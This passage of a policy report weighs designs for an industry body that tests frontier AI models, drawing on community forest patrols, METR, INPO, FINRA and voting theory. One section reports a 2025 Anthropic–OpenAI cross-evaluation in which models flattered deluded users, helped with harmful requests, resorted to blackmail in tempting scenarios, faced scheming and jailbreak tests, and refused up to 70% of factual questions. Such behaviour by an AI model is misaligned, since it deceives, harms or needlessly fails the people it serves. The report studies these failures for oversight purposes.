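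They explain the curve by two opposing effects. In a larger group, a household is more likely to leave the patrols to its neighbours. But larger groups are more likely to punish members who don't turn up, which reduces free riding. Among 113 households in groups of at least two, each extra household raised the probability of free riding by about 15% and strengthened enforcement by about 10%. Moving from weak to strong enforcement cut free riding by 52%.

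Taken at face value, these averages imply that better enforcement offsets only about a third of the extra free riding (0.10 × 0.52 is roughly 0.05, against 0.15). They support the view that both effects exist, but they don't explain why the peak comes at nine. A peak requires the balance between the effects to change as groups grow, which Yang and colleagues suggest but did not measure directly.

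The reserve did not assign the groups at random. It gave distant parcels to larger groups and paid them slightly more. The researchers checked both factors and found that neither could produce a curve that peaks in the middle. The evidence for the curve is somewhat stronger for effort than for forest cover.

Yang and colleagues expect the best group size to vary with local conditions, so nine is not a recommended size for a testing body. Conditions at Wolong were unusual. The reserve was a showcase for panda conservation, so it had plenty of money for payments and inspections, and family ties put pressure on people to do their share. Fewer inspections might have let free riding outweigh enforcement at a smaller group size, while stronger penalties might have made a larger group best.

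A more basic problem with copying the number is that a group in Wolong was the households responsible for one parcel, while the whole programme had about 1,100 households. The closest equivalent in AI is the number of testers who share responsibility for one model, not the number of members in the body. If nine evaluators all have to approve a model, each may assume that the other eight have looked carefully.

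The study also gives a reason not to judge monitoring by effort alone. Households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54% less labour on patrols than those with weak ties. Yang and colleagues found no sign that officials were protecting the well-connected households. They think loggers avoided these households' parcels because of their standing, so less patrolling was needed. A testing body that counts only tests could reward an evaluator that runs many tests over one that finds serious flaws quickly.

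### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The best-documented case of peer testing in AI had two participants, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, they ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. They also relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In much of the testing, one AI model invented difficult situations and played the user, and another scored the responses. Each model's score for a behaviour such as sycophancy is an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250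 of 80 turns.

None of the six models was severely misaligned, but all showed some worrying behaviour. When their instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks or making drugs, than Anthropic's researchers had expected. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, which here included encouraging users who seemed to have delusions. In separate scenarios designed to tempt models into misbehaving, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

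OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. Both models were very good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which prevented many false statements but made them less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in the scheming tests, while Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering than when it couldn't.

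Both companies had less access than they had to their own models, and the results suffered for it:

- Anthropic could not use any tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI could see at least some of Claude's reasoning, and published excerpts.
- Anthropic left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.
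- Anthropic's tools presented tasks in a format that OpenAI's models weren't used to. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all conversations.
- In one of OpenAI's tests, people had written the attacks to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that the test missed.

For these reasons, neither company treated the results as an exact comparison. The exercise worked better as a way to find blind spots. OpenAI's researchers found it useful that Anthropic had tested for things they hadn't prioritised, including whether a model would report its operator's wrongdoing to outsiders.

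The testing couldn't have stopped a dangerous release, because all six models were already public. It also couldn't show what the companies were building or using internally. GPT-5 came out in August, after the tests had ended.

OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard tools. But Bowman and colleagues wrote that coordination between companies "demands substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. The exchange involved only two companies, and they still thanked someone from Apollo Research for helping to arrange it. If every pair of companies in a body of 12 tested each other, there would be 66 exchanges to arrange.

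### Testing rivals' models before release

In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, called for developers to test one another's models before release. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to take part, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). With SpaceXAI, that makes eight or nine developers. If each released four models a year and tested every model from the others, they would need 224 or 288 tests a year, which would take between 47 and 60 full-time testers.

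The proposal would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, since rivals could warn of dangers before the model was released. It would also reach Chinese developers, whom the planned Standards Authority doesn't include. But an unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and a rival that tests it for three weeks learns what the model can do and roughly when it will come out. A rival could also delay a launch by asking for more tests. The binding agreement OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating that month was for their commercial models, which is much easier to agree on.

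Sharing unreleased models between American and Chinese companies would be harder still. It might be more realistic for a neutral organisation to run the tests each company designs and pass on only the results. This would keep the rivals' ideas about what to test while limiting what they learn about each other's models, but it would again require a central evaluator.

### How much testing METR can do

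The size of METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators, gives a sense of how many evaluators are available. In November 2026 its website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. If all 25 technical staff did only ten-week tests, they could complete 120 a year, enough to test four releases from each of 30 developers. Peer testing among 12 developers would need more than four times as many technical staff as METR has.

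METR can't do 120 tests in practice, because the same people also investigate incidents, build tools and do research. It also concentrates on whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. If every release needed a separate ten-week test for each of four risks, 12 developers would need 192 tests and 40 testers, and METR's staff would be suited to only some of those tests.

Money may be a less serious constraint than hiring people who can find flaws that the developers' own experts have missed. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71m in commitments over six months. At $300,000 a person, that would pay about 47 people for five years, although METR has other costs and did not say how many years the money has to last.

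METR gets its money mainly from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its risk assessments. The companies do give it free access to their models, which METR describes as significant. Free access creates a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would, since nobody at METR earns more by being lenient. But a company can still withdraw access after a harsh report, which would harm METR's work.

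Donors can stop giving, and a body that relies on them may then have to cut its testing for reasons unrelated to safety. If members instead pay compulsory dues into a common fund, and someone other than the tested company assigns the work, the evaluator has a steady income without depending on any one developer's goodwill.

METR also thinks evaluators should assess a whole company periodically, as it did with the four companies in early 2026, rather than test each model at its release, because a model can be dangerous while the company is still using it only internally. This need not cost more, since two assessments a year of 20 person-weeks each take as much work as four tests of 10 person-weeks. However, a company might release a new model shortly after an assessment and not face another for months, so a body may also want a short test at release.

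### Embedded evaluators in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could verify whether a company was keeping its safety commitments. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed them.

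METR's published work is much more limited. Besides the placement at Anthropic, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities and published their results in October. The two placements took about nine person-weeks in total, not counting preparation or writing. Two people working full-time at one developer would work 96 person-weeks a year. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no permanent placement.

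More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter about what embedding should involve, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. A developer should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on their findings.
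- Each developer should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. They should also be able to speak directly to its board.
- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be safe even if they report some.
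- Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to protect data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

Several signatories run or work for evaluators, which would get more work and better terms if developers agreed to the conditions. That is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, but not to dismiss them. It is hard to see how an evaluator could be trusted without the first and fourth.

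Meeting the five conditions would also be expensive. In a body with 12 developers, one organisation placing two people at each developer would need 24 embedded staff. Two organisations doing so would need 48 between them, almost twice METR's technical staff. Giving several organisations privileged access would also create more opportunities for leaks. A small body could probably meet all five conditions now, but a larger one might have to embed evaluators only at the developers with the most capable models.

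An evaluator who stays at one company for years may come to think like its employees. The conditions on funding don't prevent this, though rotating evaluators between companies would help. But each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and will carry knowledge of one developer's secrets to the next.

Even evaluators with good access have no power over what the developer does next. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs common measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what testers find.

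### Separate auditors under the White House accord

Under the White House accord, each of the six companies instead monitors itself and hires its own auditor. CNA reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

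The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. They could use the time to learn how the company works or to help write the standards, but helping would put them in a poor position to criticise those standards later. The standards are also internal, so six companies could have six different sets, which would make their auditors' reports hard to compare.

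It isn't clear who the auditors will be. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, so a company couldn't hire it on commercial terms unless METR changed its policy. A large accounting firm has enough staff and knows how to audit internal controls, but it would need to hire people who can test frontier models. CNA's report gives deadlines but no rule about what auditors may see or whether they will publish their findings.

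Separate auditors also duplicate overheads. If a credible evaluator needs at least ten staff, six auditors need at least 60 between them, although testing 24 models a year takes only five people's time. The total falls if several companies hire the same auditor. That auditor would resemble a central evaluator, except that each client could dismiss it separately.

The arrangement has some advantages over a pooled one. Companies don't have to agree on anything before they start, a breach at one auditor exposes only one company, and six auditors are less likely than one to share a blind spot. The companies could keep most of these benefits and still make the results comparable if all six auditors ran the same small set of core tests and exchanged the results.

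## Setting penalties that members will enforce

Monitoring changes a developer's behaviour only if getting caught costs it something. Suppose a developer gains an amount *G* by breaking a rule, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and then loses an amount *P*. On average the breach costs it *pP*, so the penalty deters the breach if

P ≥ G/p.

Suppose a developer can gain $200m by hiding a test result and releasing a model early. The penalty must be at least $400m if the body detects half of such breaches, and at least $2bn if it detects one in ten. A body that relied on repeating a random quarter of its members' tests would need a penalty of $800m.

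*P* covers everything the developer loses, including customers who leave and any profit it has to give back. Even so, few bodies could take $2bn from a member, and a startup with $50m in revenue couldn't pay $400m. Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty.

The formula also assumes that developers know how likely they are to be caught and do the calculation. *Motivating Management* (2005) describes research in which the risk that regulated companies perceived influenced them far more than the actual risk. A testing body should therefore tell its members about the breaches it finds, even if it doesn't name the company.

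### When expulsion is a real threat

An expelled member loses whatever membership was worth to it. Suppose membership saves a developer $30m a year in testing costs and gives it threat reports worth another $20m a year. If the developer looks four years ahead, expulsion would cost it $200m. The expected loss matches the gain from the breach in the example only if the developer is certain to get caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat of expulsion deters breaches worth up to $100m, and with a 10% chance, only those worth up to $20m.

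The threat of expulsion is even weaker against a developer that was already thinking of leaving. It is much stronger if customers or the law require the body's certificate, because an expelled developer would then lose its sales.

Expulsion also leaves a developer's models untested just when the body has found a reason to trust that developer less. The body can avoid this by taking away the benefits of membership while continuing to test the models.

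### Why both large and small bodies struggle to punish

Everyone benefits from punishing a member if the penalty deters other breaches, but whoever brings the case pays for the evidence and the lawyers and makes an enemy. Suppose the case costs the accuser $3m, and the deterrence is worth $30m in total, split equally among the members. In a body of six, the accuser's share is $5m, so it gains by bringing the case even without help, though each member would still prefer that another did it. In a body of 12, the accuser's share is $2.5m, so it loses money, and in a body of 40 its share is only $0.75m.

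Members are therefore least willing to impose penalties in the large groups that Olson thought needed them most. Among the households that guarded forest at Wolong, larger groups did enforce their rules more strongly. But a household there could lose its own payment because of a neighbour's neglect, which gave it a private reason to act.

A body can largely solve the problem by paying staff to investigate and bring cases, so that no member has to volunteer. Members can still protect one another, for example by cutting the staff's budget or voting against a penalty.

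Breaches are also harder to trace in a large body. Suppose secret test questions have leaked, every member had a copy, and the body can investigate only three members thoroughly. With three members it will find the source, but with 12 it has a 25% chance and with 40 a 7.5% chance. If the leak was worth $200m to whoever caused it, the penalty needed to deter it rises from $200m with three members to $800m with 12 and about $2.7bn with 40. Giving each member a slightly different version of the questions would make the source easier to find.

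Very small bodies have the opposite problem, because losing even one member does them serious damage. If the three founders in the earlier example expel one founder, frontier coverage falls from 75% to 50%. If the tests have a fixed cost of $36m, each remaining founder's share also rises from $12m to $18m. The founder that broke the rule can work this out, so it may not believe the threat. In a body of 12 equal members, expelling one would add only about $0.3m to each remaining member's share.

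### Responsible Care had no penalties

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied case of self-regulation in which nobody punished the members. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, after years of declining public opinion of the industry. The most damaging event had been the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

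Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes didn't specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to remove any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one.

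King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with non-members. Their sample had about 1,500 firms with 3,606 plants, and 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

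Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, a small gap on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly changes was about 0.4. The gap was statistically significant in the main model but not in a second one, which compared each firm with itself over time. The second model relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

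A comparison of the years before and after 1990 supports the same conclusion. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at firms outside it. They acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The codes also covered matters that the study didn't measure, such as preparing for emergencies.

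They attribute the results to membership working as a "smoke screen". A heavy polluter could share the association's good name without changing much, because outsiders found it hard to tell members apart. A testing body that never penalises anyone could attract careless AI developers for the same reason.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives a more favourable account of Responsible Care. It cites research that credits the programme's success to executives of leading firms, who put pressure on lagging firms at industry meetings. The executives may well have applied this pressure, but King and Lenox found no sign of it in the emissions.

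### Nuclear operators had a regulator behind them

Peer pressure seems to have worked better in nuclear power. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In 2010 it had 26 member utilities, about 400 employees and a budget of $99m, or just under $1m for each of the 104 reactors it inspected.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5.

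Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, the best grade, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1.

Grades also affected insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could look at them and charged less for well-run sites. The insurer also required each utility to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, no utility had ever tried to do without INPO, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the cover of any that did. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance as well as INPO's services.

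The case that made INPO's reputation also shows its limits. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter about the Peach Bottom plant to the board of its operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Pate set out these events:

- In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining.
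- After an evaluation in December 1985, INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5. The plant improved to a 4 in late 1986.
- On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.
- In September 1987, INPO gave it a 5 again.

Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter and, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019), resigned five days later, on 3 February.

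*Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns. Pate's letter describes a smaller role for INPO. He wrote that contract engineers from General Electric had reported the operators to the NRC after failing to get the company's managers to act. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) likewise cites inattentive operators and managers who failed to correct them. The chapter also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom received its first 5 more than a year before the NRC ordered it to shut down. INPO may have tightened its practice later.

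INPO found the trouble early but couldn't make the company fix it. Whistleblowers and a regulator closed the plant, and INPO's criticism then helped to remove the company's leaders. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250m, including its share of a $1.25m fine, then the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Losing permission to run the plant was therefore a much heavier penalty than the fine.

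US nuclear plants have become safer since the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the NRC was inspecting the same plants. King and Lenox point to two other differences from the chemical industry. INPO had fewer members, and regulation limited competition among them. AI developers compete fiercely, so a chief executive who hears that a rival got a bad grade may try to win its customers instead of offering to help.

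### FINRA's penalties have the force of law

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, is a self-regulatory organisation, which means it writes and enforces the rules for its own members. It is far larger than any likely AI body. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff, and expenses of $1.7bn, including those of its subsidiaries. A US brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade securities, so expulsion ends its business.

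FINRA rarely goes that far. In 2025 it expelled one firm and suspended four. FINRA's *Key Statistics* show 19 expulsions from 2020 to 2024, or roughly one firm in 850 each year. Over the same five years it imposed 1,102 bars on individuals, about 58 for every firm it expelled. A bar removes the person who broke the rules, and the firm can go on employing their colleagues and serving its customers.

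The low number of expulsions could mean that the threat works or that FINRA is reluctant to use it. Fines are more common but mostly modest. In 2024, FINRA ordered $75.6m in fines and repaid profits across 730 disciplinary actions, an average of about $104,000. If FINRA detects half of all breaches, an average penalty deters only those worth less than $52,000. But penalties vary widely between cases, and firms also risk suspension and the loss of customers.

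The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and examines its budget, governance and pay as well as its regulatory work. Government auditors check how well the SEC does this. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

Critics' first complaint is that FINRA brings fewer cases than it used to. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The firm's counts are lower than FINRA's own, with 552 actions for 2024 against FINRA's 730. Total sanctions rose by 77% to $154m in 2025, but PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025* attributes this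 largely to a single penalty, without which fines would have fallen by 15%. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour, weaker enforcement, or more problems that FINRA settled informally.

Some critics also see a conflict of interest in letting FINRA spend the fines it collects. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* says that it sets no target for fines, doesn't base pay on them, and budgets as if there will be none. This is believable because fines and other such income came to $77.6m in 2025, less than 5% of its net revenue, and it gave its members $150m in rebates that year. Critics also complain that FINRA lacks transparency and that it failed to stop Bernie Madoff's fraud, after which it set up an office for whistleblowers.

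| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 160 firms in the study (1996) | 26 utilities (2010) | About 3,200 firms (2025) |
| Who checks them | Each company checks itself | INPO's staff and peers from other utilities | FINRA's staff |
| Main pressure | Persuasion by other members | Grades shown to fellow chief executives; insurance premiums | Fines, bars, suspensions and expulsions |
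| Outside authority | None to enforce the codes | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC supervises, and membership is compulsory |

Although FINRA was the largest of the three bodies, its enforcement was the strongest, because it has paid investigators and a law makes membership essential. Three cases from different industries can't prove much, but they suggest that a large body can enforce its rules if it doesn't rely on members to punish one another.

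### A ladder of penalties for AI developers

A voluntary body has at least five penalties available, which the table arranges as graduated sanctions of the kind Ostrom described.

| Step | Penalty | Suitable breach | Does it need a law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private notice with a deadline | A late report, or careless handling of test questions | No |
| 2 | Published finding | A missed deadline, or a false claim about what a test showed | No, if members agreed to publication when they joined |
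| 3 | Loss of shared information for a fixed time | Misuse of another member's threat report | No, if the membership contract allows it |
| 4 | Referral to a regulator | A hidden dangerous ability, or refusal to fix a serious flaw | Not to refer, but the regulator needs legal power to act |
| 5 | Expulsion | Deliberate and repeated deception | Not to expel, but a law is needed to keep the developer's models off the market |

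Referral comes before expulsion because the body can go on testing the developer while the regulator investigates. INPO similarly kept inspecting the Peach Bottom plant after the NRC had closed it. The body should also be free to skip steps when a first breach, such as a leak of secret test questions, does lasting damage.

The second step may lead members to report fewer of their own flaws if they expect to read about them in the news. The body could promise to keep a flaw private if the developer reports it promptly and fixes it on time, and publish only cases of concealment and missed deadlines. INPO kept its grades from the public, but its members still faced pressure from their peers, their insurer and the NRC.

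A voluntary body could also collect fines by having each member leave a deposit. If half of breaches are detected, a $50m deposit would deter breaches worth up to $25m. That is enough to deter many small breaches, but far too little for the $200m one. A much larger deposit would discourage small developers from joining, and US courts may refuse to enforce an agreed penalty that is far larger than the likely loss.

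Somebody also has to decide when to impose a harsher penalty. Members have an incentive to spare their allies and hurt their rivals, and competition law limits what they can do to a competitor. King and Lenox conclude that "informed outsiders" may have to administer the penalties. In a testing body, these could be independent board members who rely on the evaluators' evidence. The accused developer should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the first decision.

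### Whether to wait for a law

The deterrence condition supports giving the body statutory backing. If half of breaches are detected, losing access to threat reports worth $20m deters only breaches worth up to $10m. An early release could be worth hundreds of millions, and only a government can fine a developer that much against its will or order it to withdraw a model.

Competition adds to the problem. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that careful developers lose customers to faster ones. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped a safety guarantee for new models. If the law makes every frontier developer join the testing body, none can gain an advantage by staying out. Thomas expects such a body to have perhaps a dozen members. He thinks a supervisor could watch them far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands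 of brokers, but that each member would have more political influence than a broker.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes dividing penalties between the industry body and the public supervisor. The industry body would impose the lighter ones, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. The supervisor would impose large fines and order developers to suspend models already in use. It could also act directly against a developer if the industry body didn't, and penalise the body for neglecting its duty. This would give the body a reason to enforce its own rules, since it would otherwise lose control of the case.

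Thomas favours self-regulation under supervision, and his division of labour is untested in AI. A supervisor under political control might also spare a company the government likes. The right to appeal to a court protects a developer from an unfair penalty, but it doesn't help the public when nobody imposes a penalty that is deserved.

The main reason to start without a law is that Congress may take years to pass one, whereas a few developers can sign a contract within months. They can also find out which rules work before a statute makes them hard to change. The body needs only its members' consent to issue private notices, publish findings or withhold information from a member, and if it uses these penalties fairly, it will have a record to show legislators. INPO began as a voluntary body and took about eight years to prove its influence at Peach Bottom.

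But the NRC backed INPO from its first day, and voluntary schemes without such a regulator have done badly. *Changing Business as Usual* describes one that the SEC began in 2004, which left global investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities also managed toxic coal ash under their own voluntary plan while the federal environmental regulator stood back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

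The US government could give a voluntary AI body some power to enforce its standards without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to sponsor an agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that follow the body's standards. If a developer expects $1bn in profit from federal contracts and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the threat of losing those contracts deters breaches worth up to $500m. This threat wouldn't deter a developer that sells nothing to the government, and the government would have to be willing to stop using a model it relies on.

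## Balancing specialist knowledge against broad representation

Somebody has to judge what the test results mean before a testing body can publish a finding, penalise a developer or clear a model for release. Few people can do this well, and many of them have similar backgrounds. A mistake would harm far more people, in many countries. The body therefore has to decide whose knowledge and whose agreement it needs, and these may be different people.

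### Three kinds of local expertise

Expertise is local if people have it because of where they work or live. A testing body needs at least three kinds.

One kind of specialist knowledge is expertise in a risk field. A virologist can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work in a laboratory or only sound convincing. Developers can't employ specialists in every such field, and the Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments meant to design a custom test for a specialised domain.

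Knowledge of a language or country is also specialist knowledge. A Kenyan tester may know which scams are common in Kenya and how a scammer would word them in Kiswahili, while a good translator in London might not.

The last kind of specialist knowledge is knowledge of one developer's systems, including the settings and tools that bring out a model's abilities. For example, when Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, some made errors because Anthropic's tools presented tasks in an unfamiliar format.

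A testing body can gain new kinds of expertise without adding members. Australia counted as one participant in a 2025 joint test of AI agents. Its government drew on researchers from five organisations for the test, including a national science agency, a university institute and a security company, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

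### Why people accept a body's decisions

Expertise helps a body reach the right decision, but people also have to accept the decision as legitimate. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people a decision affects, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how competent, open and accountable the procedure is, and on whether outsiders get a hearing.

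Suppose a testing body declares a model safe. A regulator in Nairobi might accept this because Kenyan testers took part, because the body published its methods and answered objections, or because its earlier verdicts turned out to be right.

Good results can partly make up for narrow participation, and broad participation can partly make up for poor results. Schmidt argued that even an excellent procedure doesn't make up for poor results or for leaving out the people affected, but that secrecy or incompetence can destroy trust in a body with well-chosen members and good results.

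A testing body will find it hard to rely on its track record, especially in its early years, because the public will notice the dangers it misses but not the accidents it prevents.

### When three specialists beat eleven generalists

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 how the accuracy of a majority vote depends on the number of voters. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, that every voter is equally likely to be right, and that voters make mistakes independently. A larger group is more accurate if each voter is right more than half the time, with accuracy approaching 100% as the group grows, but less accurate if each voter is right less than half the time.

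The theorem favours large groups only if new voters are as good as the old ones. Suppose three specialists are each right 80% of the time. All three are right 51% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 90% of the time. If eleven generalists are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 75% of the time, and about 40 of them would be needed to match the three specialists.

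The body could combine the two groups, but it matters how it counts their votes. A specialist's vote for an answer makes that answer 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely as the alternative, and a generalist's makes it 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. With independent votes these factors multiply, so their logarithms add up. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability *p* is therefore

ln(p/(1 − p)).

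This is 1.39 for a specialist and 0.41 for a generalist, so a specialist's vote should count about 3.4 times as much.

| Panel | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Three specialists | 90% |
| Eleven generalists | 75% |
| All 14, with equal votes and a coin toss for ties | 86% |
| All 14, with the best weights | 91% |

Adding the generalists with equal votes makes the panel worse than the specialists alone. Adding them with the best weights makes it slightly better, but when three specialists agree, the generalists can overrule them only if all eleven vote the other way.

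In practice, a body won't know the right weights. If a specialist judged 16 of 20 cases with known answers correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the best weight anywhere from 0.25 to 2.8. The body can more easily use the theorem to decide who votes on technical questions than to calculate how much each vote should count.

The formula also assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that both mistakes are equally bad. On those assumptions, if two specialists call a model safe and one calls it dangerous, there is still a 20% chance that it is dangerous. A body may find that too high for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and require all three to call the model safe. But three such specialists would all call a safe model safe only 51% of the time, so this rule would delay almost half of the safe models.

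### What specialists miss together

The least realistic assumption is that testers make mistakes independently. Testers who trained at the same few laboratories and use the same tests will tend to overlook the same things.

Suppose that everyone with the same training gets the same tenth of questions wrong. On the rest, they make mistakes independently and are right often enough to keep each person's overall accuracy at 80%. A majority vote of three such specialists is then right 87% of the time, compared with 90% if all their mistakes were independent. With eleven specialists, the figures are 90% and 99%. Adding more specialists with the same training cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

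A small panel loses less from shared errors than a large one, but to fix them it needs someone with different knowledge rather than more people like its existing members. On a panel with three specialists, giving that person a vote achieves little because the specialists will outvote them. It is more useful to let that person run their own test or show the specialists evidence that changes their minds.

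Some of the body's questions also have no correct answer for specialists to find. Specialists can test whether a model will give instructions for a scam, but the body must also decide whether to spend its limited testing time on scams or on biological weapons. That decision depends partly on values, and an expert in biology has no special claim to make it.

### The two costs of a voting rule

James Buchanan, whose theory of clubs underlies the earlier cost model, also wrote *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) with the economist Gordon Tullock. The book describes two costs that depend on how many members must agree to a decision. External costs are what outvoted members bear when they have to live with a decision they oppose. These costs shrink as the required number rises, and reach zero when everyone must agree. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They grow with the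 required number, and grow steeply near unanimity because each of the last few members can demand something in return for agreeing. The best voting rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

In the earlier example, each member had a 90% chance of accepting a draft, and unanimous approval became much less likely as the body grew. The table compares unanimity with a rule that requires approval from three-quarters of the members, again assuming that they decide independently.

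| Members | Draft passes if all must agree | Draft passes if three-quarters must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% (all three needed) |
| 10 | 35% | 93% (eight needed) |
| 40 | 1% | Over 99% (30 needed) |

A body that starts with three members and a unanimity rule will need to change the rule as it grows, preferably before it admits new members, since each of them could block the change. But in a body of 40 with a three-quarters rule, the same ten members could lose every vote, and they would then have little reason to stay.

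Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want different rules for decisions depending on how much each could hurt them. A testing body could update its test methods by simple majority, require a three-quarters majority to add a new category of risk, and need a developer's consent before giving anyone a copy of the developer's model.

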